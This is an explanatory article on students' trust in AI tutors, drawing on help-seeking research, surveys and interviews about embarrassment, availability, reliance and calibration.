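# Students' trust in AI tutors as patient, non-judgemental and always available

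## How students seek help, and what it means to trust an AI tutor

An AI tutor is a chatbot that a student uses to learn. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, students at schools and universities have used such chatbots to explain concepts, find bugs in code, comment on drafts and work through homework. Many say they like that the chatbot answers at any hour, never loses patience and does not make them feel stupid. Psychologists had already studied the reluctance to ask for help for decades, and their work explains much of this appeal. Whether the answers deserve students' trust and whether students learn from them are separate questions.

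Amy, a junior-high pupil in China, gave a typical reason for keeping quiet in class: "I'm scared the teacher will mock me for asking a dumb question." Her interview appears in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring for the Zhongkao, the examination for entry to senior high school. Pupils in the study often asked classmates or selected teachers for help at school, and turned to search engines and AI at home. A user of Ask ME, a course assistant evaluated in *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025), praised it as "available 24 hours, no need to hesitate to ask trivial questions".

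### General chatbots, course tutors and hints

Some students use a general chatbot. Michigan State University (2025) reported that Michele Weston, a graduate student in plant biology, asks ChatGPT for an explanation when she gets stuck on a statistics problem and keeps asking until she understands. Her earlier options for extra help were the university's help rooms and her professor's office hours.

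A course-specific tutor is one that answers from a course's own materials or that a teacher sets up for one course. Gray and Hobbs (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, describe Beacon, a tutor of this kind for university programming students. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the approved teaching materials for passages relevant to the question and the language model writes its answer from them. Gray and Hobbs argue that general chatbots often explain things in ways that do not fit the module or that assume knowledge a novice lacks. The Chinese pupils had the same complaint, and rejected mathematically correct AI solutions when the method was outside their syllabus.

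Teachers can also read what students ask these tutors. Karine Benzacar, who teaches a finance course of about 250 students at Queen's University in Canada, reads the queries to her course chatbot to find out what students "don't understand but don't ask me questions about". She built it on Cogniti, a platform from the University of Sydney. The University of Melbourne tells its staff that they can see how students use AI from Cogniti's chat histories. Students may therefore think their conversations with a course tutor are more private than they are.

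Either sort of chatbot can be instructed to withhold answers. *Tracking the Evolution of Student Interactions With an LLM-Powered Tutor* (2024) reports on a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for an introductory data science class. The tutor was given the homework problems and solutions in advance and instructed never to reveal a solution, but to guide students with leading questions. Most of the class used it, although ChatGPT was free. The University of Sydney's *AI education platform Cogniti goes global on Microsoft Marketplace* (2026) describes a looser example, a simulated football-club marketing manager who questions students' sponsorship proposals without giving direct answers. Hints can try students' patience, though. The pupils preparing for the Zhongkao resisted question-and-answer sequences they could not skip, because they wanted to decide for themselves when a problem was worth the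 time.

### Why asking for help is costly

The standard account of academic help-seeking comes from the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall. *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985), a review of the field, observed that earlier researchers had treated asking for help as a sign of dependence, immaturity or even incompetence. Students are entitled to ask the teacher for help, but they are also expected to show growing competence, and a question can look like proof that the teaching did not work.

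Asking for help can hurt students' self-esteem, because it means admitting, to themselves and to anyone listening, that they could not manage alone. Researchers disagreed about who feels this most. Some argued that people with low self-esteem ask less because another blow would harm them more, while others argued that people with high self-esteem ask less because needing help conflicts with how they see themselves. Nelson-Le Gall found that most of the evidence favoured the second view. In a 1972 experiment by Tessler and Schwartz, for instance, college students judged whether speakers in recordings showed neurotic behaviour, believing that the task reflected their own mental health and intelligence. Students with low self-esteem consulted the available guidelines sooner and more often.

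Nelson-Le Gall rightly doubted that such results would carry over to classrooms. Gray and Hobbs cite more recent research in which confident learners were more likely to seek support. Citing Karabenick and Knapp (1991), they also name the fear of seeming inadequate and the wish to appear competent as barriers to asking for help. In that work, American college students who faced a possible poor result were more willing to seek help if they had higher self-esteem, and less willing if they found asking more threatening.

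Questionnaires divide this threat into more specific worries. One item in UC Santa Cruz's *Help-Seeking*, a scale adapted from Karabenick's later work, reads "I would not want anyone to find out that I needed help," and another reads "I would feel like a failure if I needed help." A chatbot can ease the first worry, since no classmate or teacher is present. It does much less for the second, because a student alone with ChatGPT still knows they needed help.

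How students see asking for help also depends on their goals. Nelson-Le Gall drew on research that separates learning goals (mastering something new) from performance goals (winning good judgements of one's ability and avoiding bad ones). Students with learning goals tend to see asking a question as useful effort, while those with performance goals tend to see it as revealing a weakness.

Students also worry about being a burden. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) found students turning to chatbots to avoid "bothering" friends, native speakers or advisers with repetitive questions. Jean Rhodes, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told The Markup's *AI is helping students be more independent* (2025) that students also fear standing out, or expect that the person they ask will not reply. Older experiments in Nelson-Le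 Gall's review suggest a related reason. People with high self-esteem held back from asking for help when they could not return the favour, which they would not need to do with a chatbot.

### Hints, answers and the students who do not ask

Nelson-Le Gall's most influential contribution was to distinguish two purposes of asking for help. Instrumental help-seeking means asking for hints or explanations to solve the problem oneself, as when a student asks why a loop in a program never ends. Executive help-seeking means asking for the finished answer to save effort, as when a student pastes in the assignment and asks for working code. Nelson-Le Gall accepted that some problems call for executive help, but saw a danger that relying on it continually could hold back independent mastery.

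*Academic Help-Seeking and Achievement of Postsecondary Students* (Fong, Gonzales and Hill-Troglin Cox, 2023) pooled 108 studies covering 37,941 students. Seeking help when needed had only a very small positive correlation with achievement. The type of help mattered more, as instrumental help-seeking was associated with higher achievement and executive help-seeking with lower. These are correlations, so part of the pattern may arise because students who are already failing ask for answers out of desperation.

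Many students who need help never ask for it, a pattern researchers call help avoidance. Flynn Dastoor's *Attachment and Goal Orientation as Predictors of University Students' Academic Help-Seeking Intentions* cites a 1988 survey by Knapp and Karabenick in which 94% of students at a large American university said they had needed help with courses or study skills in the preceding term. According to an account of the 1988 research in *Can We Chat Privately?* (Moore, Sanders and Looby, 2023), the students who struggled most were less likely to seek help than those who struggled moderately. *Why do some students avoid asking for help?* (1998) linked avoidance to low confidence in one's academic ability. The classroom also played a part, as this link was weaker where teachers thought it their job to attend to students' social and emotional needs.

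Embarrassment is one explanation for why the weakest students stay silent. Nelson-Le Gall offered another, that learners must know enough to recognise what they do not know. She cited an experiment in which three-year-olds, who most needed an adult tutor's help with a problem, ignored the tutor more often than four- and five-year-olds did. If embarrassment keeps struggling students quiet, an AI tutor that they perceive as non-judgemental (one that neither forms nor passes on a low opinion of them for asking questions or making mistakes) should make them more willing to ask for help. But if they cannot tell that they are lost, or cannot put the difficulty into words, they will not use the tutor even if they perceive it as non-judgemental.

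### Asking a computer before language models

The idea that people ask for help more freely when nobody is watching is older than ChatGPT. Shapiro (1978), in *Help Seeking*, falsely told participants that they were doing badly at a judgement task and let them consult a set of guidelines. Shapiro separately varied whether others could see their performance and whether others could see them seek help. Participants were most likely to seek help when others could see their performance but not their help-seeking. Ten years later, Karabenick and Knapp gave students a choice between help from a person and automated help from a computer. According to Moore and colleagues, Karabenick and Knapp concluded that the privacy of a computer can increase help-seeking when failure is likely.

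There is more evidence on disclosure, the readiness to reveal something sensitive or unflattering. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. People disclosed more on a computer than in an interview or on paper, by about a third of a standard deviation on average, or a fifth when six outlying studies were excluded. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations against face-to-face interviews but only 0.20 against paper forms, which suggests that it was mostly due to the absence of an interviewer. The forms covered matters such as drug use and mental health, and they did not answer questions as a tutor does, so the findings apply to students only by analogy.

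The effect also shrank over the years but did not disappear. Weisband and Kiesler suggested that people's growing familiarity with computers might be the cause, but their indirect tests did not support this. Privacy concerns can also limit how comfortable students feel seeking help on a screen. Moore and colleagues surveyed 532 students about a university library's live chat, where a human librarian replies. Students who were more anxious about seeking information were more inclined to use the chat, but they also worried more about their privacy there, which partly offset this inclination. Students could have the same concern about AI course tutors whose logs teachers can read.

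### Trust, reliance and calibration

In research on AI tutors, trust is a student's belief that the tutor is accurate and well suited to help. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the student does with the tutor's output, and researchers have to observe it. Trust and reliance can differ. A student who calls a chatbot unreliable may still copy its answer because a deadline is close.

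Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, set out the measures of reliance clearly. They gave 432 undergraduates 14 short Python programs and asked what each would output. A chatbot recommended an answer to every problem. The researchers had written its opening recommendations in advance, eight correct and six deliberately misleading, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo handled follow-up questions. Appropriate reliance is the number of correct recommendations that a student accepts plus the number of misleading ones that they reject, divided by the total number of recommendations. In symbols:

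Appropriate reliance = (*c* + *m*) / (*C* + *M*)

Here *C* and *M* are the numbers of correct and misleading recommendations, *c* is the number of correct ones accepted and *m* the number of misleading ones rejected. Two further measures separate the ways of going wrong:

Overreliance = (*M* − *m*) / *M*

Underreliance = (*C* − *c*) / *C*

Suppose a student accepts seven of the eight correct recommendations and rejects three of the six misleading ones. Their appropriate reliance is 10/14, or 71%, with overreliance of 50% and underreliance of 12.5%. A classmate who accepts everything scores 8/14, or 57%, with overreliance of 100%. Appropriate reliance depends heavily on how often the tutor errs. If the tutor were wrong on only one problem in twenty, the classmate's appropriate reliance would rise to 95%, but their overreliance would still be 100%. The separate rates therefore matter. In this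 experiment, students followed the misleading advice 86% of the time.

Pitts and colleagues counted a recommendation as accepted whenever the student's final answer matched it, so their coding does not separate students who copied the chatbot from those who worked out the right answer alone and happened to agree with it.

In education, overreliance also means letting the tutor do work the student was meant to learn from, whether or not its output is right. In an interview with The Markup, Christian Alba, a 20-year-old college student, wondered whether asking ChatGPT for outlines and ideas for introductions amounted to overreliance, though the accuracy of the outlines did not trouble him.

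Calibration is how closely a student's trust matches the tutor's actual reliability. Trust is miscalibrated when it is too high or too low. Even a well-calibrated student, who correctly believes that a tutor is right nine times in ten, may have no idea which answers are wrong, because learners lack the knowledge that would help them identify the errors.

### Feeling safe, getting right answers and learning

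People who praise AI tutors tend to conflate three claims: that students feel safe asking the tutor questions, that its answers are accurate, and that students learn from using it. Students are the best judges of whether they feel safe. Assessing accuracy requires checking the tutor's answers, and assessing learning requires comparing what students can later do unaided with what similar students who worked without the tutor can do.

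Students often distinguish between the first two. In a cybersecurity course that *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined, 61% of those who compared the AI tutor with human teaching assistants rated it worse at clearing up confusion, and 58% rated it worse for understanding concepts. When asked to describe its advantages in their own words, students most often named its availability, followed by lower social barriers. The international students similarly accepted some risk of a wrong answer to avoid the risk of looking foolish. Heavy use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that students believe its answers, since it may only reflect how much they dislike asking anyone else.

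Feeling safe to ask questions does not necessarily lead to learning. Kelly Miller, who teaches physics at Harvard with a custom AI tutor, said that students can ask it as many questions as they like without fear of being judged (Harvard University, 2025). But Miller tied improved learning to the tutor following established principles of teaching. Comfort may encourage a student to ask a question, but the answer depends on the tutor's design as well as the student's intentions. In *Observing Without Doing*, Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 14 beginners write programs with whatever resources they chose. One asked a chatbot for guidance on getting started, which was clearly an instrumental request. The chatbot returned a complete solution, and the student spent the next nine minutes working with it.

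## What students say about AI tutors in surveys

Most students in Britain and the United States now use AI for their studies. Estimates range from about half to nearly all, partly because surveys measure different things. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. Of these, 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% in the 2024 edition. That figure includes tools such as Google Translate, the writing aid Grammarly and automatic captions on YouTube. A closer measure of tutoring is the 61% who had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts while preparing assessed work, up from 36% in 2024.

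Estimates for American teenagers are further apart. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 54% had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork and 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with one. Pew had found 26% in 2024, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), but that figure covered only ChatGPT, so the real increase is probably smaller than it looks. College Board's *New Research* (2025) put the share of high school students using generative AI for schoolwork at 84%, up from 79% earlier in the year. College Board later reported that nearly 60% did so "often" or "sometimes", which suggests that many of the 84% use it rarely.

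Students' doubts about AI have grown along with their use of it. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reported results from the American Youth Panel, which the research institute RAND runs. The share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). The share who said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking also rose over the year, from 54% to 67%. Among students who did not use AI, it was 78%, according to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, so a survey of users alone will miss some of the strongest doubts. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), which presents a national survey released in August 2026, also describes American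 teenagers as aware that AI can threaten their learning.

AI use also differs between campuses. Kalir and Chernik (2025) reported that nearly 70% of students surveyed at Duke University used AI at least once a week to help explain complex topics. Use was much lighter at St. Olaf College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota. Its *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 28% of students had never used a generative AI tool that school year, and only 13% used one often or very often. First-generation and international students were among the groups more likely to use AI frequently. They may have fewer people they feel able to ask, but frequency of use alone can't confirm this. Many students also use AI without feeling ready for it. Metzgar (2026), in *Student Use of Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that 86% of 3,839 students in 16 countries used AI, while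 23% felt prepared.

### Speed and availability

Stephenson and Armstrong asked students what made them more likely to use AI, and let them choose as many reasons as they liked. The most common were improving the quality of their work (47%) and saving time (45%). Instant support came next at 38%, while 31% chose personalised support and 28% chose support outside traditional study hours. Only 19% chose learning more with AI than without it.

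Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, found a similar emphasis among a broader group. In February 2025 they surveyed 776 adults in Germany, with an average age of almost 32, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 678 used language models for learning, just under half of them in higher education. ChatGPT was by far the most commonly used. As benefits, 84% of these learners chose instant access to information and 78% chose round-the-clock availability. Fewer chose quick clarification of difficult concepts (59%) or tailored explanations (48%).

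However, only 4% of them named the overnight hours as a usual time for studying with a chatbot, and about half had no particular time of day. Students seem to value a tutor that is always available because it answers whenever a question comes up.

Questionnaires rarely mention patience by name, so figures on it are harder to find. The closest item is in Hou, Mettille and colleagues (2024), *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences*. They surveyed 47 computing students at North American universities between July and October 2023. About 45% agreed that ChatGPT was better than the alternatives at supporting follow-up questions, while 68% agreed that generative AI tools were more convenient. A student in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey valued both patience and the absence of judgement, and was glad to be able to "ask as many times as I want without being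 turned away".

### How much the absence of judgement matters

That student was answering an open question. Stephenson and Armstrong's list of reasons had no option about judgement or embarrassment, so their ranking cannot show how much either matters. Some students who ticked "instant support" may also have been relieved to avoid a conversation with a lecturer.

Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte surveyed 460 students about AI and published their findings in the journal *TechTrends*. Al-Sibai covered the survey for the technology site Futurism in *The Secret Reason So Many College Students Are Relying on AI*, which made the widely repeated claim that many students prefer AI because it does not judge them as a human teacher or tutor would. Anonymity and a lack of judgement were among the main reasons students gave for using AI, but Al-Sibai acknowledged that the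 study attached no percentages to them. The "79%" that circulates with the story is the share of students who used AI in their studies either "very frequently" (40.2%) or occasionally (38.9%), whether or not they did so to avoid being judged.

The survey is also older than the coverage suggests. Bong, Oyarzun and colleagues (2025) reported further results from the same project in *Generative AI Tools Adapted by Higher Education Students* and dated the survey to March and April 2024. To analyse which tools students used, they kept 293 of the 460 respondents after removing incomplete, duplicate and low-quality answers. They sorted the stated uses of ChatGPT into eight groups, the largest being writing (21%) and academic assistance (18%). One respondent compared ChatGPT to "having a smart friend around". These answers describe how students use ChatGPT, not why they might prefer it to a person,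 so they tell us little about whether students find AI less judgemental.

Hou and colleagues did ask directly about comfort. Their students rated how comfortable they felt asking for help in five situations:

| Situation | Comfortable or very comfortable | Uncomfortable or very uncomfortable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asking a peer privately | 72% | 13% |
| Asking other students anonymously | 72% | 19% |
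| Asking ChatGPT | 68% | 15% |
| Asking a teaching assistant or instructor privately | 66% | 17% |
| Asking in front of other students | 47% | 26% |

The survey had only 47 respondents, so the differences among the first four rows are too small to interpret. Even in a random sample of that size, a figure of 68% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The drop for public questions is larger and fits Shapiro's 1978 finding that people seek help more readily when others cannot see them do it. It suggests that much of the comfort students feel with ChatGPT may come from having no audience. A private message to a classmate or teaching assistant offers much of the same privacy.

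Other parts of Hou and colleagues' survey are now mainly of historical interest. A third of the students never used ChatGPT for help, and online search was still the students' favourite resource overall. Students ranked ChatGPT among the fastest sources but below instructors and teaching assistants for trustworthiness. About half disagreed that it gave better-quality help than the alternatives. In separate interviews, seven of eight students preferred asking peers.

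A more recent survey also found students divided on comfort. In *Skepticism vs. Convenience*, O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) surveyed physics majors at Virginia Tech, nearly all in their first year, before and after a lesson on language models. Of the 52 students whose first survey they analysed, 42% said they were more comfortable asking a language model for help than asking their instructors or teaching assistants, and 38% disagreed. When the comparison was with classmates, 38% were more comfortable asking a language model and 40% disagreed. Convenience and deadlines were stronger motives, with 71% saying that if they used a language model, it would probably be because it was more convenient than office hours, and 65% saying it would probably be because of deadline pressure.

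These students may be unusually at ease with their teachers. Most took introductory physics in a classroom designed around working with classmates and staff, and O'Brien and colleagues suspected that students in large traditional lectures would answer differently. In the same survey, sixty per cent of the students worried that language models would make students less comfortable admitting that they did not understand something. If students take their embarrassing questions to AI tutors, they may get less practice at asking people and may hear less often that their classmates are confused too.

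Students seem to like that classmates and other people they know won't see their questions, but they may give little thought to the company that stores them. In Terzimehić and colleagues' survey, only 11% of learners were greatly concerned about privacy when using language models, and 80% took no specific steps to protect it. In the UK survey, 18% said that inadequate protection of their data made them less likely to use AI.

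### Trust in the answers

Before the lesson, 79% of the physics students agreed that language models can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy. But only 15% agreed that a language model was more helpful than an instructor or teaching assistant when they were stuck on a problem, while 56% disagreed. For conceptual explanations, 29% found the language model more helpful and 56% disagreed.

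O'Brien and colleagues also asked whether getting help on a problem could give students a false sense of confidence about their understanding. Some 58% agreed when the help came from a language model, and 27% agreed when it came from an instructor or teaching assistant. When each student's two answers were compared, 67% of students had agreed more strongly about the language model, 17% had given the same answer for both, and 15% had agreed more strongly about the human.

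Despite these doubts, 60% of students used language models at least once a week for hints or guidance, and half did so for solutions. 53% said they used them for solutions more often than was best for their learning. Few students in this class seem to have used language models because they thought them the better teacher.

Other students also favour people for the harder parts of learning. Catherine Shaw, discussing a survey with the education software company D2L, said that students who struggle to understand a concept prefer to ask peers, instructors and teaching assistants. *Understanding Programming Students' Help-Seeking Preferences in the Era of Generative AI* compares ten novice programmers who used ChatGPT to study a topic with ten who used a human tutor over the messaging service Discord. The programmers liked ChatGPT's speed but worried about its inconsistent accuracy, and preferred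 it for common topics and low-stakes questions. Similarly, the cybersecurity students rated their AI tutor below human teaching assistants for clearing up confusion.

Teenagers in the Pew survey were more favourable. About a third thought that today's AI would teach a skill better than people whose job is teaching, and about a quarter thought it would do worse. Teaching was the only one of the six tasks McClain and colleagues asked about for which more teenagers favoured AI than favoured people. But the teenagers were judging teachers in general, while the physics students had particular instructors and teaching assistants in mind.

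Students' distrust of AI answers may be fading. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, the share of students put off by false results fell from 51% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. Models have become more accurate, so students may be right to worry less. To judge that, researchers would need to know which tools the students used and how often those tools were wrong on the students' own questions.

In *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany*, Fußhöller, Lechner and colleagues (2025) report a 2024 survey of medical students at Marburg. They found that 76% of respondents had used ChatGPT for their studies, but only 41.7% trusted its results. Seventy per cent said it saved them time and 51% that it improved their understanding, but only 15.5% thought it helped them remember material in the long term. Of the 75 who answered an open question about their concerns,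 55 mentioned inaccurate information.

The 41.7% is only a rough guide, because 315 students started the survey and only 84 finished it. If none of the other 231 trusted ChatGPT, the share among all who started would be 11%, and if all of them did, it would be 84%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey doesn't show where the true figure lies between them.

Students who used ChatGPT more also tended to trust it more. The correlation was 0.374, so differences in trust accounted statistically for about 14% of the differences in how often students used it. Trust may lead students to use ChatGPT, or good experiences with it may build trust. Students who noticed its mistakes early may also have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group of frequent users.

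Terzimehić and colleagues surveyed people who learned with language models. Misinformation was the most common difficulty, reported by 68%, yet 63% used the models for factual questions. Most disagreed that the models were impeding their critical thinking, and 88% said the models had improved their learning or productivity to some extent or a great deal.

These learners did not feel dependent, but 81% of the physics students agreed that they might become dependent on language models later if they over-relied on them in their coursework. A student could agree with that statement without feeling dependent. People may also find it easier to see a problem in others. Terzimehić and colleagues cite a survey by Liao and colleagues in which academic researchers worried more about other people's use of language models than about their own. The German figures also leave out the 83 respondents who used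 language models but not for learning, most of whom doubted that the output was reliable.

### Social anxiety, warmth and trust

If students value a tutor for not judging them, that might also affect how much they trust it. The closest evidence concerns emotional support rather than tutoring. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, surveyed 159 adults in March and April 2024 and interviewed 17. Social anxiety is an intense fear of social situations and of being seen as inadequate. The researchers assessed it using participants' own descriptions, any formal diagnosis and scores on a standard questionnaire, and excluded people whose answers conflicted.

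Participants who trusted chatbots more were much more willing to use them for help with social anxiety. Those with severe symptoms were also more willing to use them, and tended to trust them more readily. The interviews suggested that people with severe symptoms based their trust on support without judgement and replies that seemed to understand their feelings, while people with milder symptoms cared more about accuracy and technical reliability. Wang and colleagues call these emotional trust and cognitive trust.

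If the same pattern holds for AI tutors, it would be worrying, because the students most relieved to have a tutor that does not judge them might also pay the least attention to whether it is right. But a student learning calculus often cannot tell whether an explanation is correct, whereas someone seeking reassurance can tell whether a conversation was reassuring. Wang and colleagues advertised for people who experienced social anxiety and for people interested in chatbots for it, so their participants may have started out more favourable than most. Being willing to use a chatbot is also very different from depending on it.

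In *Do We Know What They Know We Know*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, but avoided them for fear of being judged. They used AI because it was accessible and private, even though they doubted its competence. One student said of privately checking things with AI, "I use it way more than I probably should."

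Trust means different things in the two studies. Pal and colleagues' students were judging competence, while Wang and colleagues included feeling supported as part of trust. A student could feel well supported by an AI tutor but doubt its competence, and a single question such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?" would not separate the two. Pal and colleagues also inferred reliance from what students said they preferred and did. Eight students' accounts can show that someone may use a source they distrust, but not how common this is or how often these students accepted a wrong answer.

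### What students cannot report

Few surveys in this research have both a good sample and good questions about judgement. Stephenson and Armstrong weighted more than a thousand responses to resemble the student population, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but offered no option about judgement. The surveys by Hou and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues asked about comfort but had only about 50 respondents each. Hou and colleagues recruited through computing groups on Discord, Slack and Reddit, which probably reached students who were already comfortable asking for help online. Students too embarrassed to ask anyone for help may also be unlikely to volunteer for a study about it.

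Students may also misreport what they do. O'Brien and colleagues kept their survey anonymous, and everyone involved in the research or grading left the room, but the researchers still thought students might understate their use. The share agreeing that language models can leave them with false confidence rose from 58% before the lesson to 88% after it. However, fewer students took the second survey, and the researchers could not match individual answers because the survey was anonymous, so some of the increase could reflect which students took the second survey rather than changed opinions.

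Students' beliefs about how AI affects their learning are even weaker evidence. Heather Schwartz of RAND told Education Week (2026) that thinking AI harms your critical thinking does not prove that it does. The same caution applies to students who are sure AI has helped them.

O'Brien and colleagues' lesson included an exercise showing that students' confidence can exceed their ability. Students used a language model of their choice to learn about the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's observed frequency when its source or the observer moves. The instructors told them to expect a second problem after the first, and encouraged them to take notes and ask the model follow-up questions. In the first problem, an observer moved towards a stationary source. Nearly all the students solved it, and most then rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. In the second, the source moved instead,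 which requires a different calculation, and students could use only their notes. Most got it wrong, and many of those seemed confident in their answers. No comparison group learned the first problem from a person, so the exercise cannot show that the language model caused the overconfidence. But anyone surveying the class between the two problems would have concluded that most students understood the Doppler effect.

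## What interviews show about embarrassment and asking people for help

In interviews, students can explain what they keep from teachers and classmates, and why a chatbot feels different. They often hold back questions that would show how little they know. Gray and Hobbs interviewed students about Beacon, their course-specific programming tutor. One student, who had never written code before university, remembered finding some first-year questions embarrassing: "oh my God, I don't even know this."

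Students also hesitate to ask for the same explanation twice. A participant in *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* feared that a person would get annoyed at repeating things, but said AI "will be more patient and will not get annoyed". A mathematics student who had an AI tutor go through a problem line by line liked that "it would never get impatient with me".

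Some students avoid dealing with a person when they have the choice. *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* (2026) describes a university course in which students practised an audit by interviewing either a teacher or a chatbot. In a spring 2025 survey, students who had picked the chatbot gave various reasons, and six answers mentioned that it was less stressful than interviewing a teacher. Others were glad they would not have to interrupt a talkative teacher to get to the next question. The teachers surveyed only students who chose the chatbot, so the answers do not show how common this nervousness was. Students who are nervous about interviewing people may be the ones who most need the practice.

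### What novices asked ChatGPT and a human tutor

Penney, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes, Perceptions, and Interaction Strategies of Novice Programmers Studying with ChatGPT*, recorded both what students asked and what they said about asking. They recruited 20 students from introductory programming courses at an American public university in 2024. The students' classes had not yet covered the study's topic, pointers, which are variables that store the memory address of other data. After a short quiz, ten students studied pointers for ten minutes with ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, while the other ten messaged a human tutor over Discord. All 20 then retook the quiz and gave an interview.

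Nine of the ten students who used ChatGPT opened by asking what a pointer is, or something close to it. The most common opening with the human tutor was about the disadvantages and dangers of pointers, which five students chose. Six of the human tutor's students also explained what they already knew or why they were asking, while none of the ChatGPT students did. Penney and colleagues suggest that students may add this background partly to seem less ignorant.

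Other explanations are possible. The quiz's only long-answer question was about the dangers of pointers, so students who opened with it may simply have wanted the answer. Nine of the human tutor's students were graduate students, compared with six in the ChatGPT group, and graduate students may be more used to framing questions. People also give a tutor background so that the tutor can explain at the right level.

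The interviews are clearer about embarrassment. One student said that people cannot ask a tutor "simple and silly questions" because the tutor may think, "You don't know this small thing." Another called himself "socially awkward" and avoided in-person tutoring for fear of looking "dumb". A third contrasted typing a question with standing in front of someone and making eye contact. All three had just used the human tutor, and their comments suggest that some of the relief students feel with ChatGPT comes simply from typing their questions.

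### Why students ask a chatbot they distrust

Six of the ten students who used ChatGPT said they would not use it to learn a new topic, and two more would not rely on it alone. Half of the human tutor's students trusted their tutor to teach them unfamiliar concepts. Even so, students felt more at ease asking ChatGPT basic questions. *Understanding Programming Students' Help-Seeking Preferences in the Era of Generative AI* reports the same preference, but it describes the same 20 students, so it adds no independent support.

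This is not a contradiction, because students consider how it feels to ask as well as how much they trust the answer. "What is a pointer?" is embarrassing to ask a tutor because it is so elementary, but ChatGPT is likely to get it right, and students can quickly catch a mistake by checking a textbook. With an advanced topic, students have less reason to be embarrassed, since nobody expects them to know it already, and more reason to worry about an error they might miss. It therefore makes sense to take basic questions to ChatGPT and harder ones to a person.

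This approach depends on the chatbot being reliable on elementary material. One student said that "you need knowledge" to tell whether ChatGPT is right, and a student who has to ask what a pointer is has very little. These students used GPT-3.5, which was far weaker than the models of late 2026, so their caution may have been more appropriate then than it would be with a current model.

The study's numbers add little. Penney and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in questionnaire measures of trust or in improvement on the quiz. With ten students in each group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large for ten minutes of study.

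### Beacon as a first step before the lecturer

Gray and Hobbs hoped that Beacon would bring hesitant students closer to their lecturers by giving them somewhere private to start. In September 2026 they reported a test with 15 computing undergraduates at a British university. The test used the openly available model GPT-OSS-120B. Each student did six programming tasks in one sitting and completed questionnaires before and after. Gray and Hobbs then interviewed five of the students and four lecturers.

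Before trying Beacon, 62.5% of students said they sometimes avoided asking for help even when they needed it, and 75% felt anxious when they did not understand a topic. (These percentages fit 16 respondents but not 15.) Afterwards, 13 of the 15 agreed that Beacon made it easier to seek help privately. Eight agreed that it reduced their own anxiety when they were unsure, fewer than the 14 who thought it could help students with low confidence or the 12 who thought it could help students who feel judged. Gray and Hobbs also asked directly whether students felt more comfortable asking Beacon than asking a tutor, but they give no figure for the answers.

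The wording of the tasks may have influenced the results. Gray and Hobbs introduced one problem as the kind "students often avoid asking tutors because it feels basic". For another, they asked students to imagine that they had not felt comfortable asking a tutor to explain again. Students who had just read these descriptions would think of embarrassment when judging what Beacon was good for.

Students and lecturers both described Beacon as a first step. One lecturer imagined students seeing how far they could get with it and then going "one step higher" if they were still stuck. But one student whom Gray and Hobbs quote in support of this idea expected people to be "more free to ask something like Beacon rather than go to you", which sounds more like replacing the lecturer than preparing to see one. The students had already finished the module, so they had no coursework questions left to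 take to a lecturer. The study shows that they liked the idea of a first step, but it could not test whether they would go on to ask a lecturer.

Beacon's answers could be discouraging too. Students complained that it gave long, templated replies to small questions. One said an enormous reply could make someone too shy to ask a teacher "feel further behind than they are". One lecturer thought Beacon best suited students in the middle of the ability range. If so, the struggling students with the most gaps in their knowledge to hide might get less from it.

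### A tutor for mathematical proof

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, interviewed 19 students from a university discrete mathematics course, who had longer to get used to their AI tutor and used it for real homework. One part of the tutor used OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1 to review students' written proofs and highlight the problems. The other was a GPT-4o chatbot that the researchers had instructed to guide students with questions, although it would give the solution to anyone who kept asking.

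One student liked that the tutor "doesn't sleep". Another compared it with office hours, where students ask one question and then wait a long time for another turn. However, eleven of the 19 students reported no significant change in how they did homework, and many still tried problems alone first, then asked classmates or went to office hours. Twelve found the tutor's feedback less thorough than a teaching assistant's, or less aligned with the course.

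One student used the tutor when they had some idea of how to proceed, and went to a teaching assistant when completely lost. If embarrassment were guiding the choice, one might expect the reverse, since a lost student has the most to be embarrassed about. The choice makes sense if the tutor is good at finding a mistake in a proof but worse at getting a student started. Other students felt differently, including one who was more willing to begin a problem because help would be there if needed.

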